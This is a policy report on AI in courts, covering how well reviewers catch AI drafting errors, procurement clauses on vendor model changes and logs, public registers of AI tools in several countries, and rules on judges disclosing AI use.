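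The appeals figure is reassuring but a weak measure of quality, because people may not notice an error or may lack the money to appeal. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment, and it found a slight improvement. Two Pakistani lawyers who graded pairs of opinions blind agreed with the model about as often (71% of the time) as with each other (73%). But the judges had submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, and may have chosen their better ones.

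Judges trained on JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as judges who took the general course. They also asked it to improve text more often and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. A court that tests a tool with trained volunteers and then gives it to untrained staff should expect different results.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

Human review can miss serious AI errors. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after such errors got past their chambers. According to the ABA Journal, one ruling referred to nonexistent parties and allegations, and the other misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations. These incidents do not show how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows how many they caught.

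The Los Angeles experiment has better evidence. Worledge and colleagues looked at the cases where the assistant's recommendation was wrong. Students who saw the wrong recommendations still got most of these cases right, but generally fewer than students working without the assistant. The tool led some reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, though its correct recommendations prevented more mistakes than its wrong ones caused. But the session lasted only four hours, and the researchers warn that people may come to rely on the tool too much over weeks or months.

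Psychology gives some reason to expect this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites experiments in which jurors and judges showed *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. A finished draft could have the same effect. A Los Angeles judge who spoke to CalMatters feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

Omissions are especially hard to notice. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent to analyse public comments on a federal rule. It produced a structured memo with citations in 18 minutes, and only its search records showed that it had read just the top ten results for each search. A judge who checked every citation in the memo would not have known which objections were missing.

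A court can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known mistakes into drafts from closed cases. It mixes these with clean drafts and gives them all to the people who will review the tool's work. The inserted mistakes should resemble the tool's own and include omissions, such as a deleted argument. Reviewers should know that the court runs such checks, but not which drafts contain errors.

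If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. At those rates, between 20 and 67 of the 200 bad drafts in the earlier example would get through. The court should repeat the check after several months of use, because reviewers may have become less careful by then.

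## Contract terms that keep information coming after the purchase

Vendor documents and local test results describe one version of a tool on one date. After that, the developer may retire the underlying model, the vendor may change the tool's system prompt or search method, and other customers may discover faults. Unless the contract requires the vendor to send updates, the court will keep relying on the information it had when it signed.

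In a footnote to M-26-04, OMB only asks US federal agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to a language model already under contract.

### Model terms a court can copy

The most detailed American terms are in a clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) issued in late September 2026, after two rounds of public comment. It is in force as a *class deviation*, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The clause covers language models that process government data, including assistants inside office software. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, even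 those users accept with a click.

The table compares this clause with the contract list in paragraph 30 of CEPEJ's guidelines and with Brazil's resolution, whose Article 20 governs purchases of generative AI.

| Term | GSA clause | CEPEJ, paragraph 30 | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model change | Yes, with time to try the new model | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tests by the buyer | Yes, on the live product | Not listed | Not in Article 20 |
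| Audits | Access to an audit trail | Regular security audits | Outside audits or periodic reports on security, if the court requires them |
| Usage logs | Summary of recorded actions | Not listed | The court's own system must record use |
| Incidents | Vendor reports material violations of the clause within 72 hours | Transparent procedures, no deadline | Court reports within 72 hours; no deadline for the vendor |
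| Reuse of data | Service providers get only the access the contract requires | No retraining without express authorisation | Only for expressly authorised purposes |
| Exit | Permanent deletion, with a written record | Deletion after a set period | Termination if the vendor breaks Brazilian law or defies a court |

CEPEJ's list mainly protects data. A vendor could satisfy all eight items and still replace the model without telling the court. The guidelines recommend regular performance audits, but in a separate paragraph that a purchasing officer copying the list could miss. They also state a preference for systems that run on publicly controlled infrastructure. A court that runs an open model on its own servers decides when the model changes, but needs staff to maintain it.

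In Brazil, Article 20 bans private language models for high-risk purposes, so courts negotiate with commercial vendors only over low-risk uses such as summarising documents. The National Council of Justice also requires electronic case systems to display a list of the models they use, with version numbers, and to update it after any significant change. But Article 20 does not require vendors to tell courts about such changes, so courts have to write that duty into the contract.

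The EU has voluntary model clauses that public buyers can attach to a contract, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other tools. The March 2025 edition makes many of the AI Act's duties contractual obligations to the buyer. Under the full version, the vendor must give the buyer the technical documentation and instructions for use, update both after a substantial modification, and cooperate with audits. A court can therefore obtain documentation that the Act reserves for authorities, and can do so before the Act's own duties begin. The clauses leave price and liability to the main contract. The parties could still dispute whether a new model is a "substantial" modification, so the court should state in the contract that it always is.

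### A model change, with and without notice

Suppose a court uses a drafting assistant that its vendor built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of this model on 30 November, and it recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. The vendor would therefore have had 61 days to move its product to another model.

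When another company retires the model, the GSA clause gives the vendor five business days to pass on the notice. The vendor must also use its best efforts to provide access to the successor model as soon as it is available. The table assumes that the vendor needs six weeks to adapt its prompts and search system to the new model.

| Date | With the GSA terms | Without a change clause |
|---|---|---|
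| 30 September | The vendor receives the notice | The vendor receives the notice |
| 7 October | The court learns that the model will retire | The court hears nothing |
| 11 November | The court gets access to the new version and starts testing | The court hears nothing |
| 30 November | The court accepts the new version or stops using the tool | The new model takes over |
| December | The court compares live errors with its test results | Reviewers find more errors and don't know why |

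Suppose the switch to a new model raises the share of drafts with a fabricated citation from 0.5% to 3%. A court that produces 10,000 drafts a year would go from about one such draft a week to nearly six. If reviewers catch four in five, about 12 get through in ten weeks, compared with two under the old model. Each judge may see only one or two bad drafts in that time, so the court may not notice a pattern unless someone collects the reports.

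With the change clause, the court can repeat its original test on the new version. It would expect about nine of 300 drafts to contain a fabricated citation, up from one or two, which is a clear enough warning to stop the switch. But if two lawyers each spend 20 minutes on every draft, the grading alone takes 200 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for both. That is nearly all of the 19 days between 11 and 30 November.

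When the vendor itself decides to replace a model, the GSA clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to provide a test period of 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The clause sets no minimum test period when another company retires the model. Developers publish retirement dates, so a court that knows which model its tool uses can still look up the date. The contract should therefore name the model and its version.

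Vendors can change a tool without changing the model's name. When a vendor identifies a material change that makes outputs less accurate or weakens safeguards, the GSA clause requires it to report the change within seven days. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the harm found. But a vendor that does not test its updates will not identify the harm, so the reporting period will not begin. A better term for a court would require notice before any change to the model, system prompt, search system or filters, along with new results from the vendor's own tests.

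A vendor that gives notice of a new version can still withdraw the old one, so the court needs the right to stop using the tool and stop paying for it if the new version fails the test. GSA's clause lets the government suspend use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem.

The right to test must cover the product that staff use. GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users, and requires the vendor to make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Zava recommends trying this during the pilot. The court should also reserve the right to share its test results with other courts.

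### Logs and incident reports

A usage log lets a court find the cases that a faulty version affected. If the court learns in February that a tool has misread dates since 30 November, it needs to know which drafts the tool produced during that period and who used them. The log should therefore record the user, the time, the model version, the documents the tool retrieved, and the output.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. If a vendor stores the logs on its own servers, the court could have few logs to keep. Six months may also be too short, because an appeal can take longer. The contract should give the court a copy of the logs in a usable format and set a retention period that matches the court's appeal deadlines.

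GSA's clause requires a summary of the system's intermediate steps, the models it used and the sources it retrieved. The summary covers only what the system already records, so the vendor of a product that keeps few records can disclose little. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". For example, a court could learn from a log that the tool retrieved a witness statement, but not whether the statement influenced the draft.

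Logs are also sensitive because a judge's questions to a research tool may reveal which way the judge is leaning before the ruling. The definition of "government usage context" in GSA's final clause would suit courts well. As Will describes it, the term includes information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works, even if this becomes clear only when several records are combined. In Brazil, vendors must offer options to delete prompt history or not store it, while the court's own system records when staff use generative AI to help draft judicial acts. This gives the court the record it needs for an audit without requiring the vendor to keep a history of each judge's questions.

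The contract should give the vendor a shorter deadline for incident reports than the court has. A Brazilian court must report an incident to the national committee within 72 hours, including its causes and the corrective measures. The vendor may be the only one that knows the causes, so the court should require an answer from it within, say, 24 hours. GSA's 72-hour rule covers only material violations of the clause itself, so a series of fabricated citations might not count. The contract should count serious errors in the output as incidents and require the vendor to report those that other customers find.

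### Court data and the end of the contract

Limits on a vendor's reuse of court data protect confidential files. They also keep the court's test cases out of the vendor's next model, so the court can use those cases again. A ban on training should therefore cover test cases, reviewers' corrections and prompts as well as live case files.

When a contract ends, GSA requires the vendor to permanently delete government data and custom work, including backups, and to document the deletion in writing. The requirement also covers any model weights trained on the data and search indexes, which a vendor might otherwise keep after deleting the original files. The court should export its logs and test results before the deletion, since a party may still challenge a decision that the tool helped to draft.

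Ending a contract also costs money. If the government does so because the vendor is at fault, GSA's clause caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. On an order the size of the Los Angeles court's $314,000 contract with Learned Hand, the cap would be $78,500. A court that has built its work around one product could easily spend more than that on retraining staff and moving files.

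### Making disclosure a condition of payment

A duty to send documents is weak if the buyer has no remedy when they don't arrive. A late model card rarely causes a loss that the buyer can prove, and a minor breach does not normally justify ending a contract. OMB offers a way around this problem in M-26-04 by telling agencies that they should identify the relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract".

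An agency lists in the contract the documents it expects and labels them "material", meaning the requirement is important enough for the agency to withhold payment or end the contract over it. If the vendor fails to supply one, the agency identifies the failure and asks for a correction. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate for default, which means ending the contract for nonperformance. The label makes it harder for the vendor to argue that the missing document was a formality.

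Labelling a contract requirement as a condition of payment matters under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. A vendor takes a greater legal risk if it sends invoices while hiding that it does not meet a material requirement. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that such a label is relevant to whether a falsehood was material, but does not settle the question.

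OMB writes that agencies "should" use the device, which is weaker than "must", and it covers only the documents on M-26-04's two lists, which don't expressly include new test results after a model change. A court that borrows the idea can add those results to its own list. Because termination would leave the court without a tool, it can also choose a milder penalty, such as holding back 10% of each quarterly payment until the vendor delivers updated error rates. Once in a signed contract, such a term would generally outlast the memorandum.

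### Bargaining power and joint purchasing

Large vendors sell on standard terms, and a court with twenty users has little chance of changing them. Even GSA had to make concessions. Its first draft said that vendors "must" provide the 30 or 15 days of parallel access, according to the consultancy Winvale, but the final clause requires "reasonable efforts". GSA also dropped a licence to use a vendor's system for any lawful government purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir still asked the agency to withdraw the rule, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

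Some of the resistance is reasonable. BSA, a software industry group, argued that firms offering a language model they did not build probably could not comply with the June draft unless they ran a custom system for the government. A reseller cannot promise to keep a model available when the developer decides when to retire it, but it can promise to forward the developer's notice within a few days. A court should be suspicious of a reseller that refuses to do so.

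Rights to audit and test also cost money to use. A court with no technical staff may receive an audit trail that nobody reads, or 30 days of access to a new model that nobody tests. According to Zava, an evaluation window is of no use to a buyer without its own test suite. A small court that will never use a broad audit right should probably trade it for a fixed set of test results after every major update.

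Joint purchasing is the best answer to both problems, because courts that buy together offer the vendor a larger contract and can share the work of testing. If ten courts divide the 200 hours of grading in the earlier example, each contributes 20 hours. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts are already testing the same product and could pool their cases even without a joint contract. But a pooled test measures average performance, and a court with unusual files would contribute only 30 of the 300 drafts, too few to show whether the tool works well there.

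American state and local governments, including their courts, may also buy information technology through GSA's schedule contracts, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers. GSA planned to add the AI clause to these contracts in November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A state court would still have to confirm that the clause's rights extend to it, because GSA wrote the clause for the federal government.

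In Brazil, courts can share the work of assessing AI tools without having to buy them jointly. A national committee can examine a commercial tool on behalf of all courts, restrict it to low-risk uses, and revisit the decision if the vendor changes its terms. The resolution also directs courts to share technology and discourages them from developing the same tool separately. The committee's review spares small courts from judging every product alone, but a mistake by the committee could affect courts nationwide.

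## Public registers of AI tools

A register of AI tools is a public list of the tools that institutions use, with the same fields for each entry. It lets a defendant, a journalist or another court find out that a tool exists, while contract terms and vendor documents are available only to the buyer.

The United Kingdom has one of the most detailed registers. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies fill in a template for each tool and publish the record on GOV.UK. The standard dates from November 2021, and the government made it compulsory for departments in February 2024.

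### Who has to file in the United Kingdom

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers government departments, plus agencies and similar bodies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. It exempts bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the courts. But HMCTS, the courts service for England and Wales, is an executive agency, so the tools it provides to judges appear to be covered, though a chatbot that a judge pays for privately is not.

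A body must file a record for any tool that interacts directly with members of the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. A tool that only sorts or scores cases within a wider process can also require a record. The duty begins at the pilot stage, and the body must update the record when it retires the tool.

Under this policy, whether software is in scope depends on its use. Software that reads handwriting is out of scope when it digitises an archive but in scope when it reads paper application forms, because applicants whose handwriting it misreads may be refused. This is a better test for transcription tools than the European high-risk class, which excludes them.

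The body that uses the tool writes the record. It can withhold information that it could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, such as for national security or commercial reasons. Under the policy, it should give a vaguer description in most such cases instead of leaving the field empty. Public bodies should also warn vendors about the disclosure when they invite bids. This timing makes sense because a vendor has little reason to cooperate once it has been paid.

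Enforcement is weak. The scope policy contains no penalties and does not require anyone outside the public body to check a record against the tool. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) lets a body comply by showing how it plans to publish. A body that needs central approval for high-risk digital spending must explain how it meets the requirement, but answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection.

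### One record, field by field

The prison and probation service for England and Wales (HMPPS) published the record *Violence in Prisons Estimator* on 28 April 2025. The record opens with a short description for general readers, followed by a much longer technical part. The table summarises the main fields.

| Field | What HMPPS discloses | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner may be involved in over the next year | What score leads staff to act |
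| Role in decisions | Staff see it beside the prisoner's history; it also feeds a tool that recommends a security category | How often it changes the recommendation |
| Scale | Staff used the category tool for about 50,000 first decisions and 83,000 later ones in a year | How many prisoners moved to a stricter prison |
| Inputs | Age, plus seven measures of past assaults and time in custody | How consistently staff record assaults |
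| Performance | "Significantly outperforms" a prisoner's past assault rate | Any error rate |
| Bias | The model passed three tests | Results for each ethnic group |
| Appeals | Prison complaints, monitoring board, ombudsman, courts | Whether prisoners are told their estimate |
| Maintenance | Automatic checks, and a full review every 18 months | What the reviews found |

An estimate of 2 means prisoners of a similar age and history were on average involved in two incidents in the following year. The model adds up contributions from its inputs, so staff can see how much of an estimate comes from age and how much from past violence. Warning flags mark estimates that may be less reliable because the prisoner is new to custody or has a serious assault on record. A prisoner's lawyer could use this information to argue that staff should give the estimate less weight.

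The performance field is much less useful. HMPPS doesn't state how much better the model's predictions are than simply using the assault rate, or how often they are badly wrong. It trained the model on prisoners from 2023 and tested it on prisoners from 2019, although the tool has to predict future behaviour. Someone serving a long sentence could be in both groups, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The training data also left out people who spent less than 95% of the following year in custody, so the model may work less well for those on short sentences. HMPPS evaluated this choice but did not publish the result.

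The bias tests have a similar gap. They found that the estimates do not directly depend on any legally protected characteristic except age, and that other data do not cause "unjustifiable" differences between groups. But if officers are quicker to record an assault by a Black prisoner than by a white one, the model learns from records that are already biased. Publishing accuracy by ethnic group would give outsiders something to examine, but it would not fully solve the problem, because the recorded outcomes could be biased too.

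HMPPS built this tool itself, so no vendor could object to disclosure. For a purchased tool, the template also has fields for the supplier's name and role and how the public body bought the tool. If an in-house record has no error rate, a record that relies on a vendor's cooperation probably won't have one either.

### How complete the British register is

The register grew slowly at first. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found only 33 records in January 2025, eleven months after filing became compulsory. The committee, which scrutinises public spending for the House of Commons, concluded that slow progress on transparency and standards was putting public trust at risk. It asked the technology department to report on compliance within six months.

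Publication of records then sped up. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reported 125 in spring 2026. *Document type*, a GOV.UK index page, listed 155 by late November 2026.

Ministers have given inconsistent figures for the number of published records. In July 2025, one told Parliament that public bodies had published over 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In November, another said "over 36" in an answer also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, but that figure was probably out of date. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside collection, contains 136 records from 73 bodies.

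These counts don't show how many records are missing, because nobody has published the total number of tools that need a record. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish records for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March of that year. The target did not cover agencies such as HMCTS and HMPPS, or any tool a department had overlooked.

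The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* allows a rare check, because it gives the record status of many of the ministry's tools. With figures up to September 2026, it marks eight projects as "pending", which means that the record is still in progress. All eight had at least reached the pilot stage, when the duty begins, and four were already in wide use:

- Judicial Transcribe, which turns hearings into notes throughout the Immigration and Asylum Chamber
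- Justice Transcribe, which has summarised more than 1.5 million probation meetings since October 2025
- online probation check-ins, which compare a video of the person with a photo on file
- a mapping tool that matches the locations of people wearing GPS tags with recorded crimes

The missing record for Judicial Transcribe matters most to courts. The government has described the tool's accuracy as "strong" without giving a figure, which it could publish in the record's performance field. The ministry has published records late before. Its record for the violence estimator, which prisons had used since 2019, appeared more than a year after filing became compulsory for departments.

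Registers hold very few records where filing is voluntary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request lists just two from police forces, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands.

### The European database

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk court tool to register itself and the product in an EU database before the product goes on the market. A public authority must then register its own use of the tool, with a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act does not exempt courts. Unlike the British rule, it also bars a public authority from using a high-risk tool that it finds is unregistered.

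The EU AI Act's database could be more useful to litigants than the British register because the 2024 text of the Act requires vendors to include the instructions for use, which litigants cannot demand from vendors themselves. Tools for law enforcement, migration and asylum go into a section that the public cannot see, so a litigant could look up a judge's drafting assistant but not a police tool that predicts reoffending.

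Vendors must also register tools on the high-risk list that they consider exempt because the tools perform only a limited role, such as sorting claims by subject. The European Commission tried to abolish this duty in the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, legislators kept the duty but simplified the information vendors must enter.

It was right to keep the duty for vendors to register tools they have exempted from the high-risk rules, because outsiders would not otherwise know about the exemption. But the duty to register a tool's use applies only to high-risk tools. The public could therefore learn that an exempted claims-sorting product is on sale in Europe, but not which courts use it. Ordinary transcription software is not on the high-risk list, so neither the vendor nor the court has to register it.

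Court tools have no compliance record yet because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The grace period for products already on sale may leave the database incomplete for several years after that.

### What auditors found in other countries

American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, under a 2020 executive order and a later statute. Each inventory lists one use per line, with less explanation than a British record. The inventories cover the immigration courts, but not the federal judiciary or state courts.

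The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these inventories in a December 2023 report. Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five provided complete information on every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their data. The combined inventory published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, though the higher count doesn't necessarily mean the data was more accurate.

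The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. No law requires public bodies, including courts, to register their algorithms, but the government has pressed ministries to list their high-risk ones. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on a survey in which 70 central government organisations named 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these systems, about 22, were in the register.

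Auditors first compiled their own list of 433 AI systems in Dutch central government, then found that 95% of them were missing from the public register. This is the best available measure of how much a register misses, because the auditors' list did not depend on the register. Filing was voluntary and the list included experiments, so a missing entry does not necessarily mean that a rule was broken.

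Canadian federal departments must publish the completed questionnaire that determines an automated decision system's risk level before the system goes into use. This requirement does not apply to judges' decisions or to tools outside the federal directive on automated decisions. The published questionnaires are more informative than a simple list of tools because readers can see the answers behind each score.

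In spring 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario published a list of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. The official portal had only 18 assessments at the time, though many of the tools would not have needed one. In November 2025, the federal government released the first version of a broader AI register, with more than 400 systems.

### Brazil's platform and its 178 projects

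Brazil has the only national register designed for courts. Its Sinapses platform began as a place to store, train, test and share AI models, and the National Council of Justice has since made it a public register. Courts must publish their risk evaluation of a tool there before offering it on the judiciary's shared digital platform. For high-risk tools, they must also post the findings of impact assessments in reports the general public can understand.

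The Sinapses platform also has to record failures, so a court can learn from another court's abandoned project, which few other registers would allow. If a court cannot remove discriminatory bias from a tool, it must cancel the registration and explain why in a report. If a tool turns out to fall under one of the resolution's bans, the court must record in Sinapses why it stopped using it. The national committee on AI must publish its reasons when it reclassifies a tool, as well as an annual report with audit results.

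The resolution also covers AI that courts did not buy. If a court provides no suitable tool, its judges and staff may subscribe to one privately, but judges and managers must periodically report this use to the local oversight office. The reports go to the national committee, not to a public list. They could still help close the gap left by procurement rules if people disclose the tools they use.

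The figure usually given for AI in Brazilian courts is 178 initiatives. It comes from the National Council of Justice's 2024 survey, which University of Oxford's *Brazil* (2026) describes as the most recent. The council has run the survey every year since 2020, and the courts report their own projects. In the previous edition, according to Depieri and Meier's *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, 62 of 91 courts reported 140 projects, of which 63 were in use or under development and 77 were still at the planning or initial stage.

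Some of the 178 initiatives are therefore probably not working tools. Depieri and Meier also cite research which found that courts had abandoned over 65% of recorded projects by the end of 2023. Because the count is based on declarations, it misses any project that a court forgets or prefers not to mention, and nobody seems to have done an audit like the Dutch one. The Oxford researchers conclude that monitoring compliance with the resolution remains difficult.

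### CEPEJ's catalogue of court tools

CEPEJ has run a public catalogue of AI tools, the Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and Artificial Intelligence, since 2023. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), adopted in June, lists 176 tools in the catalogue, including 51 added in 2025. Decision support was the most common category among the new tools (33), followed by information and assistance services (25). Many tools belong to two categories.

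Filing is voluntary. Members of CEPEJ's network of national contacts supply most of the information, anyone can suggest a tool through an online form, and a board of experts reviews the entries. Each entry gives a tool's name, purpose, starting year, status, country and intended users. A court can use these fields to find other courts with a similar tool, but they do not include accuracy, price or known faults.

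The total number of entries is not a count of AI systems in European courts, because some countries list the modules of a larger system separately and federal states may list similar tools under different names. The catalogue also includes general products such as Gemini and Copilot, older digital tools that may not use AI, and an Australian website that helps separating couples divide their property.

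The most important finding in CEPEJ's 2026 report is that countries have no systematic way to gather and analyse data on the effects of their AI tools, so the catalogue could not collect this information. CEPEJ also found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, although people report that it makes legal work faster. Adding a field for "effects" to a register would achieve little unless courts also tested their tools and had results to publish.

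### The registers compared

| Register | Is filing compulsory? | Are courts covered? | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, ATRS | Yes, for central government | The courts service, but not judges | 155 records, November 2026 | Tools in wide use with no record |
| EU database | Yes, from December 2027 for court tools | Yes | None yet for court tools | Courts need not register exempt tools |
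| US inventories | Yes, every year | Only courts within the executive | Over 1,700 uses, December 2024 | Gaps or errors at 15 of 20 agencies in 2023 |
| Dutch register | No | No duty to file | About 22 of 433 known AI systems, October 2024 | Most tools missing |
| Canada, assessments | Yes, for federal automated decisions | No | 18 assessments, spring 2024 | Narrow scope |
| Brazil, Sinapses | Yes | Yes | 178 projects, 2024 survey | Courts declare their own projects |
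| CEPEJ catalogue | No | Yes | 176 tools, June 2026 | No data on accuracy or effects |

Compulsory filing helps, but the American and British results suggest it is not enough. Someone also has to check the records against the tools in use. For purchased tools, contracts and software invoices would be a good starting point, because institutions have to keep them anyway.

### Who reads the entries

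Few members of the public seem to read registers. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* acknowledges that people may not actively look for this information. When the 2026 report was written, the English version of CEPEJ's catalogue had 15,423 views and the French version had 3,483. These are respectable numbers for a specialist site, but page views do not show how many people visited, who they were or what they did with the information.

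Australia requires federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI, rather than a record for each tool. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a year after the statements became compulsory, many were hard to find or uninformative.

The known readers of these registers are mostly professionals. CEPEJ reports that the European Criminal Bar Association cited its data in a submission to a United Nations expert on judicial independence, and that a research centre used its first report for a panel discussion. In the United States, GAO has used the federal inventories to track the spread of generative AI, finding that uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

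Brazil provides the best example of readers using a register to find possible problems. Researchers used a draft of the current resolution to classify the tools that courts had declared on a public panel in 2023. They judged almost 30% to be high-risk and a few too risky for courts to develop at all. Depieri and Meier used the same panel to identify a negotiation tool in the state of Rondônia that analyses sentiment in voice and text conversations. The voice analysis may be unlawful, since Brazil now bans emotion recognition from biometric data. They also identified a tool in Ceará that predicts whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, but found no public information on its accuracy. They do not report that either court changed or dropped its tool as a result.

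Entries missing from registers have had a clearer effect. In late 2024 the Guardian questioned Peter Kyle, then British technology secretary, about the lack of transparency in government algorithms. Kyle accepted that the public had a right to know, and a batch of new records followed in December, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. The department had said that records were already on their way, so the newspaper may only have sped up their publication.

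No study or official review seems to have documented a register entry leading to a corrected decision or a successful legal challenge. Such cases may exist, since a lawyer who finds a tool in a register has no reason to report the outcome there. Better evidence could soon come from the British Government Digital Service, which evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Its progress page does not give the results.

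One likely reason for the lack of challenges is that an entry describes a tool, while a complaint or appeal concerns a particular decision. A prisoner moved to a stricter prison would have to suspect that software played a part, find the HMPPS record and ask for the estimate. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of public attitudes for the British government, found that people want to be pointed to such information before or when they encounter a higher-risk tool. HMPPS could do this cheaply by enclosing a printed copy of the record and the prisoner's own estimate with the written decision.

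## When judges and courts must say that they used AI

A litigant who finds a court's drafting tool in a public register doesn't know whether the judge used it in their case, and few courts have to tell them. English judges have no general duty to disclose their use of AI, Brazilian judges may choose whether to disclose it, and Colombian judges must state which tools they used and how. Many courts regulate only which tools judges may use and how judges must check the output.

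### Places with no duty to tell the parties

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. They must still read the underlying documents themselves, check anything an AI tool gives them before relying on it, and take personal responsibility for material produced in their name. If their staff use AI, judges should discuss with them whether that use is appropriate.

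Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October. It allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that a judge must verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a central steering group will assess new products and uses before they go ahead.

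Neither report mentions a duty to tell the parties that a judge used AI. The statement is meant to complement the earlier guidance, so judges apparently still have no such duty. The public can read the rules for English judges, but a litigant can't find out whether a judge followed them in a particular case.

Spain also relies on controlling the tools. *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026* (Delgado Martín, 2026) summarises the judicial council's new instruction. Judges may generally use only systems supplied by the justice administrations or the council, which audits them. They may use other tools to study public sources, as long as they enter no court data. An official tool may draft a decision only at the judge's request, and the judge must then review the draft personally and in full. The summary lists no duty to tell the parties that AI was used.

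In New York, an interim policy from October 2025 lets judges and staff use approved products from Microsoft, GitHub and Trados Studio, as well as the free version of ChatGPT. An approved product may still be unsuitable for a particular task, according to the policy. Wang (2025), in *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*, describes rules on training, confidential data and checks for bias, but mentions none on disclosure to litigants.

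### Staff who must tell the judge

New South Wales has some of the strictest limits on judges' use of AI. Guidelines that its Chief Justice issued in November 2024 bar judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence for a judgment, or proofread a judgment. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that judges should also require their associates and researchers to disclose any use of generative AI to them.

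Victoria's courts had no such guidelines until May 2026. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) bans generative AI for judicial decision-making, but lets judges use approved AI tools to summarise case materials, build chronologies, help with legal research and proofread. Judges should give their staff clear directions on how to use AI and how much to disclose, apparently to the judge. The guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties about AI use. The court published a practice note at the same time, but it covers documents that court users file, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. The County Court has since issued its own judicial guidelines, as Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) reports.

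Victoria distinguishes between using AI to support a decision and using it to make one, but outsiders cannot easily check which happened. An incomplete summary can also influence the outcome. The guidelines state that summaries are not a substitute for reading the submissions, but a party cannot know whether the judge read them.

### Two American orders and an unpublished policy

Two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings in 2025. Lawyers in both cases had pointed out the mistakes that July.

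The judges acknowledged the cause only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them on 6 October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, according to Particle News' *Federal judges say staff used ChatGPT, Perplexity in withdrawn, error-filled orders*. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that both judges said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review. Neals now bars clerks and interns from using generative AI for research or drafting. Wingate requires a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

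A duty to disclose AI use in the order might not have prevented these errors. A judge can disclose staff's use of AI only if staff report it, and these drafts went out before the usual review. Reliable disclosure to the parties therefore requires rules like those in New South Wales, under which staff must tell the judge when they use AI.

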